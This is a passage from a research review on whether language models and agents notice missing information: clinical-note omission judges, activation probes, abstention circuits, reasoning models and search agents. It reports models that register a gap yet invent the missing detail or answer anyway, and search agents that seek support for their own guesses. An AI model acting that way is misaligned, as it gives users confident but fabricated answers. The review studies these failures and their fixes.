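The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. When the researchers added the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. Most of the rest of the improvement comes from judging each fact separately. Giving the judge the list and letting it reason raised discrimination to 0.699, still below the pipeline's.

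The last step also matters, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average of the verdicts. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

The list also has to be selective. Another judge checked each note against about 62 facts per consultation, without filtering out unimportant ones, and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

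GEPA found the same method in an earlier search. Its winning prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but the judge couldn't do this because reasoning was switched off during the search. With reasoning switched on, the same prompt worked as a detector in a single call. The judge gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower.

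| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, commissions | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the user sees | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

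The single call catches about 50% more omissions than the pipeline but raises more than twice as many false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so on single notes they seem to differ only in their threshold. These estimates are rough because the single call raised just seven false alarms among 112 clean notes, and the pipeline three. The single call's detection rates also come from a majority vote over three runs, while its price appears to be for one run.

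The pipeline's flags are more useful to a doctor, who can look up one named fact instead of rereading the transcript. But the pipeline is poor at finding commissions, because adding an invented fact to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A company would need a second judge to catch invented facts.

### How far to trust a flag

Suppose that 100 of 300 notes have an omission. The pipeline would flag about 25 of those and 5 of the other 200, so about 82% of its flags would be right. The single call would flag 37 notes with omissions and 12 without, so about 75% of its flags would be right. If only 15.4% of notes had omissions, as in the companion audit, these shares would fall to about 62% and 52%.

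The absence of a flag is much less informative. In the same example, the pipeline would leave 270 notes unflagged, and 75 of them (28%) would have an omission, compared with 33% of all notes before the check. With the single call, 25% of unflagged notes would have an omission. A doctor who stopped reading unflagged notes closely would miss most of the omissions.

Fox and colleagues also tried both methods on 261 notes from the companion audit, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error.

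| Real notes | Omission confirmed, flagged | No error confirmed, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |

At these rates, if a third of real notes had an omission, only about half of either method's flags would be correct. The false-alarm figures are upper limits, because the audit's strict panel rejected some genuine errors and real notes leave out more than the corrected ones. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. When the researchers lowered the single call's threshold from 10 to 8, that method caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. They chose that threshold on the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones, but a company would clearly need to set a threshold using its own notes.

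The pipeline correctly flagged 45 real notes, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the omission the panel had confirmed, based on the words the two descriptions shared.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but restated elsewhere. For example, a finding might be missing from "Examination" while the doctor's assessment still relies on it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single call flagged 4 (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

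This is arguably correct behaviour, since a reader of the whole note can still find the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that the restatement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases they built, so a reader who checks only the usual section would miss it. That is a real fault in a note, but the fact is misplaced rather than missing. Without these 57 notes, the pipeline would have caught 30.5% of the omissions and the single call 44.1%.

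### Human reviewers and the researchers' interests

Physicians, unlike the judges, don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of factual errors. If this result carries over to clinical notes, people miss omissions because they miss errors of all kinds, whereas models have particular trouble with omissions. But checking a short message differs from checking a note against a transcript, and Fox and colleagues didn't test physicians on their benchmark.

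The authors designed the pipeline they recommend, and they sell evaluation software through their company, Composo. The pipeline also resembles the way they built the benchmark, since both start by using the same model to list facts from the transcript. They answer that the cruder 62-fact judge does about as well on pairs, even though it uses different prompts and a different model to make the list. But that judge also starts from a list, so the real notes are a better test, and both methods produced many more false alarms on those.

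A physician examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But this physician is one of the authors, and nobody outside the team has checked the judges' verdicts. The team has published the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements on it, so others can check them.

### The same asymmetry in answer keys

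Omissions are also harder to find than errors in material far simpler than a consultation. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers used for marking. In one task, each key was supposed to list every word that the lexical database WordNet gives for a particular meaning. The researchers added two wrong words to some keys, deleted two correct words from others and left the rest unchanged.

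| Model | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words wrongly added per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but mostly because it added many more words of every kind. The keys it revised would therefore have contained more wrong answers.

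A stronger model, GPT-5.1, seemed almost equally good at finding wrong words and missing ones until the researchers accounted for false alarms. They gave it a second task that left no room for disagreement about meanings. The model was given 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and an answer key that should have listed every word that fits the rule. GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the wrong words planted in the keys and restored 63.6% of the deleted ones. But it also removed something from 64.0% of the intact keys and added something to 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 95% interval for the 9 includes zero. On the WordNet task, the result for missing words was −27 points.

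This correction is harsh because it counts any addition to an intact key as a false alarm but credits the model for a missing word only if it names that particular word, which it would rarely do by chance. The 9 points may therefore understate how well GPT-5.1 finds omissions. The same applies to wrong words, so the difference between the two figures is more believable than either figure alone.

Chen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than the attention hypothesis from AbsenceBench for why missing answers are hard to find. A reviewer can catch a wrong answer with one check because it is already written in the answer key, but it has to think of a missing answer before it can check it. Even a reviewer that judges individual answers perfectly may fail to think of the missing one.

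This also explains why listing the facts helps. The transcript contains every fact the note could have left out, so the pipeline can list each one and check whether it is in the note. Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit when models had to write the key for the 15-word task themselves. GPT-5.1's F1 rose from 67.3 to 97.6 out of 100 with reasoning switched on, which let the model try the rule on each word.

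The researchers always used 15 words in that task, so they, like Fox and colleagues, didn't vary the amount of irrelevant text. But with so few words to check, a long context can't be the reason GPT-5.1 overlooked the missing ones.

The method depends on a good list, and some tasks have no source to copy one from. Chen and colleagues had models draft an answer key ten times and then judge every proposed answer. The combined drafts contained at most 55% of the right answers, and the filtered keys were no better overall than a single draft. In the payment job, the agent could use the new provider's documentation to list every value the integration needs, then look for each one in the repository. If the documentation doesn't mention that the contract sets a timeout, the agent would have to think of the timeout itself.

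## Whether the model registers the gap internally and still answers

In the payment job, the agent may write the 30-second placeholder into the settings because it never registered that the real timeout was missing, or it may register the gap and fill it anyway. It may also add a comment such as "adjust timeouts if needed", but nobody would take that to mean that the repository lacks a value from the contract. The number in the settings file is the same in all three cases.

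The remedies differ, though. An agent that doesn't register the gap needs help finding it, such as a list of required values, fewer similar-looking files or a better model. If it registers the gap and answers anyway, further checks would only repeat what it has already found. The company then has to change what the agent does next through training, or block the answer with a separate program. If the agent's comment is vague, the company needs a stricter report format, for example with a field for the missing value and the places the agent searched.

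The answer alone can't show whether the model registered the gap, so researchers have also looked for evidence in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and in the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Reading a gap from the activations

At every position in a text, each layer of a model produces a list of thousands of numbers. To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on questions that they have labelled answerable or unanswerable and record these numbers at one layer, often at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They then fit a simple classifier:

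score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A higher score means that the question is more likely to be unanswerable. The model itself stays the same.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable question higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, an AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, and 0.97 to about 2.7.

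A probe can score well by picking up the wording of the questions. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) reports that probes reached AUROCs of 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware, a set that mixes factual questions with unanswerable, often philosophical ones. But a classifier that only counted the words in each question reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise, the same kind of probe reached 0.69–0.73 and the word-count classifier reached 0.59. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best.

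Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used tests whose wording reveals less about whether a question can be answered. They probed six open models on maths problems that lack a quantity and on passages that lack the answer. One passage set, based on MuSiQue, includes an answerable and an unanswerable version of every question. The unanswerable version replaces a paragraph that the model needs with the most similar paragraph that lacks the answer. On this set, word counts predicted whether a question was answerable no better than chance (AUROC 0.48).

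The researchers trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on another without adjusting it. AUROC was 0.77–0.97 between the two maths sets and 0.77–0.90 between the two passage sets, so the probes had learned something about missing information that was not specific to one dataset. Between maths and passages, AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, layer and dataset. At 0.17, the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round. A company couldn't assume that a probe trained on maths problems would work on its repository.

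These probes show that the activations contain information about the gap, but they don't show that the model uses it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) tests whether this information affects behaviour. The researchers added candidate patterns to a model's activations and chose the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable".

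### Using the probe as a gate

Kamiński and colleagues also tested using a probe to decide when a model should abstain. On single questions, they replaced the model's answer with a fixed abstention whenever the probe's estimated probability of a gap exceeded 50%. This raised the share of correct responses across four models from 31.5–42.7% to 51.5–60.9%. Using a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary instead worked better, with 58.2–66.3% correct.

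The threshold was the main problem. On two of the models, a gate trained on other kinds of question flagged 94–99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, though the probe still usually ranked questions within each set better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe can have a good AUROC and still make a poor gate.

Probes trained on single questions failed in a different way on conversations. The researchers wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. The probes were at or below chance in the middle and later layers of three of the four models, and in 74–98% of conversations they indicated too early that the user had supplied enough information. New probes trained on the conversations reached 0.93, but word counts reached 0.91, so the new probes' score is weak evidence of a separate internal signal.

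With one of the new probes as a gate, the model asked a clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that information was missing. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came at the right time, compared with 54–58% for questions asked at random. Yet the gate lowered the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-9B completed from 76.4% to 69.3%. Even with a gate based on the true labels, the share was only 72.1%. Having the model restate everything the user had said, before giving its final answer, raised the figure to 83.7%. This model seems to have made poor use of the answers it received. Detection was not the main obstacle, since perfect detection didn't help.

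### Changing the components that favour answering or abstaining

Probes read a model's activations, whereas Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, changed them. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, a set of questions that nobody can answer. For each question they calculated a margin from the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

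Δ = (highest logit of any other token) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention).

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The researchers looked for the parts of the network that control this margin by putting an adjustable gate on every attention head and every MLP sublayer, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the tuning with pressure to open every gate, then with pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted the pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of all components. Some components in the circuit promote answering ("commitment"), and others promote abstention.

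The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times. The d′ column below is calculated from their average error rates.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% | 1.1 |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% | 1.0 |

Amplification changed how readily the models answered but hardly affected their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. It worked much like the strict warning that Claude Opus 4.7 received in AgentAbstain.

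Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often but lowered the AUROC of the margin by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered it by 0.17, so despite their name, these components seem to carry much of the information about which questions are answerable.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the errors occur because support for answering builds up through the earlier layers, while the push towards abstention comes mostly in the last fifth of the network and is often too weak to reverse the decision. This may be how a model comes to answer an unanswerable question, but the table suggests that simply strengthening the late push would also make it decline more questions it could answer.

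A small classifier that took each component's contribution as a separate input was better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and lowered the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32.0% to 12.7%, which implies a d′ of about 1.8. The components therefore contain information about the gap that is lost when the model adds their contributions. Some of the gain probably comes from training on labelled examples from the same datasets, because it shrank to 6.9 points on two new ones. The classifier may also be using the wording of the questions, since word counts alone reach an AUROC of 0.94 on KUQ.

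### Reasoning models that notice and continue

A reasoning model's written working can show more directly that it noticed a gap. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable maths problems, mostly ones where something was missing or ambiguous. In one problem, the model has to find the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which is never defined. The researchers prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if information was insufficient.

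The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing detail, such as a shipping charge that wasn't in the problem. Other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after writing that the problem might lack information.

The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models usually explained correctly, but this is weaker evidence because the question reveals that the problem can't be solved.

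Probes on the activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, mostly exceeding 80% by the end. By then, a model may already have written that a condition is missing, so the probes could be detecting that statement.

When such a probe indicated a gap, the researchers added an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depended on missing information, and cut the reasoning short. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then abstained on 73.9% of the unanswerable problems in a test set, up from 21.1%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

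An abstention can be too vague to help. The 7B model gave the right reason for 61.9% of the unanswerable problems, and about one in six of its abstentions did not correctly explain what was wrong. Warnings are also unhelpful if they appear everywhere. When Wagner told a model to check premises, it challenged both sound and false ones, with 57% false challenges. Using a probe to trigger the same instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

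### Training a model to judge before solving

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measure how often a model that notices a gap acts on it. A language model reads the reasoning and marks whether it recognises that information is missing. Abstention given detection is then

A@D = (responses that detect the gap and abstain) / (responses that detect the gap).

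The Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many slices remain. The model lists the given facts, notes that the total number of slices is missing, writes "UNANSWERABLE" and stops.

Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from 1,091 examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes eight responses to each question and training favours the ones with higher rewards. The reward has four parts:

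- 1 point for following the format, which includes stopping right after a verdict of "UNANSWERABLE".
- 1 point if the final response matches the verdict.
- 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question.
- Up to 0.1 points either way for length, only on failed responses. It favours shorter failures on unanswerable questions and longer ones on answerable questions.

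The researchers compared this with a prompt telling the model to check for missing information and with plain reinforcement learning, which used only the third part. The tests covered maths, history, science and medical diagnosis.

| Model and method | Gap detected | Abstained | Abstention given detection | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 0.0% |
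| Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 0.4% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 0.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 5.3% |

The original models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had noticed a gap. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this failure, partly because the format doesn't let the model continue after a verdict of "UNANSWERABLE". It also made DeepSeek notice many more gaps. Qwen noticed no more gaps than it did with the prompt and still missed over a quarter of them.

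Most of Judge-Then-Solve's advantage over prompting could come from a greater readiness to abstain. Its d′, which takes false alarms into account, is no higher than with the prompt. For DeepSeek, d′ is about 2.7 with the prompt and 2.6 with Judge-Then-Solve, and for Qwen it is about 2.7 with the prompt and 2.2 with Judge-Then-Solve. These values are imprecise because the false-alarm rates are so close to zero.

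### Rewarding a model for stopping

A model that notices a gap early can still waste effort on the rest of its reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The researchers designed a reward that penalises whatever comes after that:

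reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or justified abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies the gap. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40, it gets 0.625. Stopping after sentence 12 would earn about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the remark about missing information, but in practice the reasoning became shorter and the remark came no later.

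The comparison with people used 24 maths and common-sense questions. The 83 people who passed the attention checks, out of 126 recruited, recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did, and their reasoning on unanswerable questions was at least as long as on answerable ones. But the human task was probably easier, because people had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models were warned that information might be missing but had to write their own responses.

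Training four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by a similar amount, but it barely shortened the reasoning. The efficiency term therefore mainly reduces computation. A simple penalty on length shortened the reasoning more but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points.

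### Whether distractors weaken the internal signal

None of these studies measures how the signal for a given missing fact changes as distractors are added, and the maths problems contain almost no irrelevant text. Two other experiments come closer to doing so.

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) varied how closely a single passage resembled the question. Gemma 3 27B gave wrong answers to 1.9% of the trivia questions it couldn't answer from memory when given a random passage, and to 25.1% when given a similar passage that lacked the answer. In Llama 4's activations, random passages became distinguishable about halfway through the network. Similar passages began to separate from ones that contained the answer only much later, and never fully.

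This suggests that near misses weaken the signal and don't merely make the model more willing to answer. However, the main analysis reduces the activations to two dimensions, which may hide a difference that a trained probe could find. The probes that Kamiński and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0 still reached 0.84–0.90 on MuSiQue, where a near miss had replaced the needed paragraph. Yeh and Li added more distractors only when a passage with the answer was present, so they didn't test whether many near misses would do more harm than one.

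*Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document in steps of 10%, up to about 40,000 tokens in some tests, and trained probes on their activations to detect when they had read enough to answer. The probes had F1 scores of 87.2–91.1. Asking the models directly whether they had enough information gave F1 scores of 52.6 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 83.1 for one with 70 billion, so the larger model was much better at reporting what its activations contained.

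But the needed fact always appears eventually in this test, and longer portions are more likely to include it. If the documents were equally long, a rule that labeled a portion sufficient whenever it ran past the halfway point would score about 75 to 80. The scores can't show whether the signal would still be detectable when the fact never appears and the model has read 40,000 tokens of other text.

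A direct experiment would use invented facts, as RIKER does. Each context would have one version with the fact and one with a neutral sentence in its place. Contexts would be 2,000, 16,000 or 128,000 tokens long, filled with unrelated text, text on the same topic that offers no answer, or near misses that do offer one. The experiment would need to vary similarity and length separately because *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that, when models retrieve facts that are present, competing passages cause most of the decline in performance as contexts get longer.

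For every condition, the researchers would record the model's answers and its activations at the end of the prompt. They would apply the probe trained on the short, unrelated contexts unchanged, and also train a new one. Both are necessary because, as the conversations show, a probe trained in one setting can fail in another where a newly trained probe succeeds.

If the new probe's AUROC fell along with the d′ of the answers, the distractors would probably be stopping the model from registering the gap, and filtering the context would be a better remedy than a gate. That would also fit AbsenceBench's hypothesis that a missing fact gives attention nothing to match. If AUROC stayed near 0.95 while fabricated answers became more common, the model would be registering the gap and answering anyway, and training like Judge-Then-Solve would address the right problem. If only the unchanged probe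 failed, a company would have to train its gate on contexts like its own. Outside researchers could run the experiment on open models, but only a closed model's developer can read its activations.

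## Search agents that turn correct refusals into answers

A search agent chooses its own queries, so it builds the context from which it answers. After each query, the search tool adds the best-matching passages to the context, and the agent answers or searches again. If the collection lacks the answer, each further search adds passages that resemble the question without answering it. An agent that makes eight searches and gets five passages each time can collect up to 40 such passages.

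These passages can be harder to reject than a fixed set of hard negatives, because the agent may search for its own guess. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) found in *Search Engines Never Say No* that Claude models often searched for the answer they already suspected. In the payment job, an agent that suspects a timeout of 30 seconds might search the repository for "timeout 30" and find the placeholder in the test file.

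Search doesn't always reduce correct refusals by much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. A search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates for the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

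### Questions with one broken step

The losses are larger when the unanswerable part is one step in a longer question. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions known to be unanswerable and used links between Wikipedia pages to add answerable steps before or after them. The resulting 889 questions have two to five steps. The unanswerable step comes at the start of 216 questions, in the middle of 231 and at the end of 442.

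The step fails because it contains a false premise (486 questions), nobody knows the answer (317), or the user left out a necessary detail (86). Only the last group resembles the payment job.

One question asks for the most valuable team on Forbes' list in the same league as the team Bo Jackson currently plays for, but Jackson retired from professional sport in the 1990s. Without search, Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out. With search, it made seven queries, found that Jackson is an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and named the most valuable team in their league.

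A response counts as correct only if the model declines, asks for clarification or qualifies its answer, and does so for the right reason. A model that declined the Bo Jackson question because it couldn't find Forbes' list would get no credit. The researchers separately count runs in which a model answers as if the question were valid and runs in which it uses all eight searches without giving a final response. They did not instruct the models to abstain, and they switched off the models' reasoning modes. A language model graded the responses, and its labels matched a human reviewer's in 75 of 86 cases.

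### Fewer refusals, but not always more answers

The table shows the share of all questions with each outcome.

| Model | Correct refusal, without → with search | Answered anyway, without → with search | Searches used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% → 42.9% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% → 26.8% | 47.4% → 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% → 24.0% | 58.7% → 39.9% | 33.9% |
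| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% → 18.7% | 60.6% → 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% → 16.2% | 47.2% → 26.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% → 29.5% | 59.3% → 59.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% → 17.0% | 64.2% → 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% → 25.2% | 68.8% → 72.7% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% → 15.6% | 72.0% → 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% → 13.8% | 74.6% → 35.5% | 50.4% |

With search, correct refusals fell for nine of the ten models. Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4–67.3% of the correct refusals and turned 4.2–16.9% of the other outcomes into correct refusals. The exception was Qwen3.5-397B, whose score rose slightly. Without search, it refused correctly in 41.4% of cases. Search overturned 20.4% of those refusals, a loss of 8.4 percentage points, but turned 16.9% of the remaining cases into correct refusals, a gain of 9.9 points.

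When search overturned a refusal, the model did not always give an answer. Eight of the models answered fewer of these questions with search than without it, and six used all eight searches without giving a response on at least a third of the questions. Getting no response is unhelpful for the user but less dangerous than getting a wrong answer. Xie, Sun and colleagues did not ask for a final answer after the eighth search, so some of the unfinished runs might have ended in a correct refusal if they had.

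Some of the overturned refusals may also be due to chance, because each model was tested on each question only once in each mode, and a repeat without search might have changed some outcomes too. But chance is unlikely to have lowered the scores of nine out of ten models.

### Where the gap lies and what causes it

With search, all ten models did best when the broken step came last. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 38.5% of those questions, compared with 16.7% when the broken step came first and 7.8% when it was in the middle. When the broken step is last, the question asks directly for the thing that can't be found, rather than mentioning it only as part of the description of something else.

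The three groups also differ in question type and length. False premises, which the models handled best, make up 41% of the questions with the broken step at the start and 59% of those with it in the middle or at the end, so this difference can't explain the low scores for the middle. Length might, because only questions with at least three steps have a middle step, and GPT-5.4 scored 38.2% on two-step questions but only 19.0% on three-step ones.

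The rate of correct refusals depended as much on the cause of the gap as on its position. It ranged from 17.1% to 59.0% for false premises, 11.0% to 27.4% for unknown answers and 1.2% to 11.6% for missing details. A model can find a page that contradicts a false premise, but it can't find what the user forgot to mention by searching. For example, one question about the criteria "we" had to meet when adopting the euro instead of the pound didn't identify "we". Qwen3.5-397B answered as if "we" meant the United Kingdom, with and without search.

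When the models refused, they gave the right reason 84.7–98.4% of the time. More often they failed to refuse at all, sometimes with the necessary evidence already in their context. Asked when the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica* had a first number-one pop hit, GPT-5.4 retrieved enough information in its first search to show that the question made no sense. It kept searching until it reached Olivia Newton-John and gave the release date of "Magic". This may be an example of the gap between detection and abstention described in the previous section, though having the evidence in its context doesn't prove that the model detected the problem.

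### Separating the passages from the searching

HopRefusalBench can't isolate the effect of distractors, because giving a model a search tool adds text, adds steps, and suggests that the answer can be found. It also has no answerable versions of its questions, so it can't measure false alarms.

A better experiment would keep the tool and the number of searches fixed and vary what the tool returns: near misses, random passages of the same length, or nothing. Another group of models would get the near misses all at once, without a tool. To test whether expecting to find an answer matters, the experimenters could tell half the agents that the collection may not contain one. Every condition would also need a version with the answer present.

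Chandradevan and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They started with a collection of 21 million passages and deleted those containing the answers to 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA. The search tool then returned either the five remaining passages it ranked highest, the same passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, an empty list, or a message that it had found nothing reliable. The table shows how often each agent abstained.

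| Agent and questions | Passages | Passages with warning | Empty list | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 15.2% | 20.6% | 85.6% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.3% | 16.0% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | 15.6% | 17.5% | 25.3% | 34.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 40.7% | 41.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Natural Questions | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
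| Claude Sonnet 5.5, HotpotQA | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

The retrieved passages are a likelier cause of the lost abstentions than the search tool or the extra steps. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers given with ordinary search results copied words from an irrelevant passage. Having a search tool was not enough to prevent Qwen3-8B from abstaining, since it abstained on most questions when the tool returned no passages. Extra steps don't seem to have been the problem either, since on HotpotQA the message made it search 4.1 times on average instead of 1.4, and it still abstained 97.3% of the time.

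An empty list removes the near misses, but it is also a sign that the search failed, so this comparison changes two things at once. Random passages would remove the near misses without giving that sign, but the researchers did not include them.

Sonnet 5.5 hardly reacted because it, like Opus 5.5, often answered from memory. With ordinary search results, the two models were right without any supporting passage on 28–42% of the questions. A system prompt telling the agents to answer "unknown" if the results didn't support an answer raised Opus 5.5's abstention on Natural Questions from 0.4% to 21.4%, but the abstentions mostly replaced correct answers. Its correct answers from memory fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Testing whether such models notice missing information would require facts they can't remember, like RIKER's invented leases.

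A real search tool also has to detect when its search has failed. For Qwen3-8B's queries, a simple predictor based on the search scores detected 16% of the unanswerable questions from one set and 37% from the other, while wrongly rejecting results for 5–7% of the answerable ones. A language model judge detected 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, but wrongly rejected results for 28% and 34% of the answerable ones.

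### Training and the habit of searching on

An agent may also expect to succeed because of its training. Developers often train search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer costs no more than abstaining. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, calculated what happens when a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining costs nothing. If the agent's chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when

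p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Training usually sets λ = 0, which makes any guess with some chance of being right worthwhile. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to 3–14% within 100 steps.

The tested agents were also poor at distinguishing deleted evidence from intact evidence, abstaining only 5–10 points more often when it was deleted. This is partly excusable, because an agent that fails to find intact evidence has good reason to abstain.

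Rewarding abstention helps, but the size of the reward matters. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that a fixed reward of 0.05 taught a model without prior search training to refuse 99.9% of questions. They made the reward larger for questions the model usually got wrong. In a model that had already learned to search, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

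Expecting to succeed doesn't fully explain why agents keep searching. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions. The agents called these results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching until their budget ran out. The researchers also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they kept searching. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

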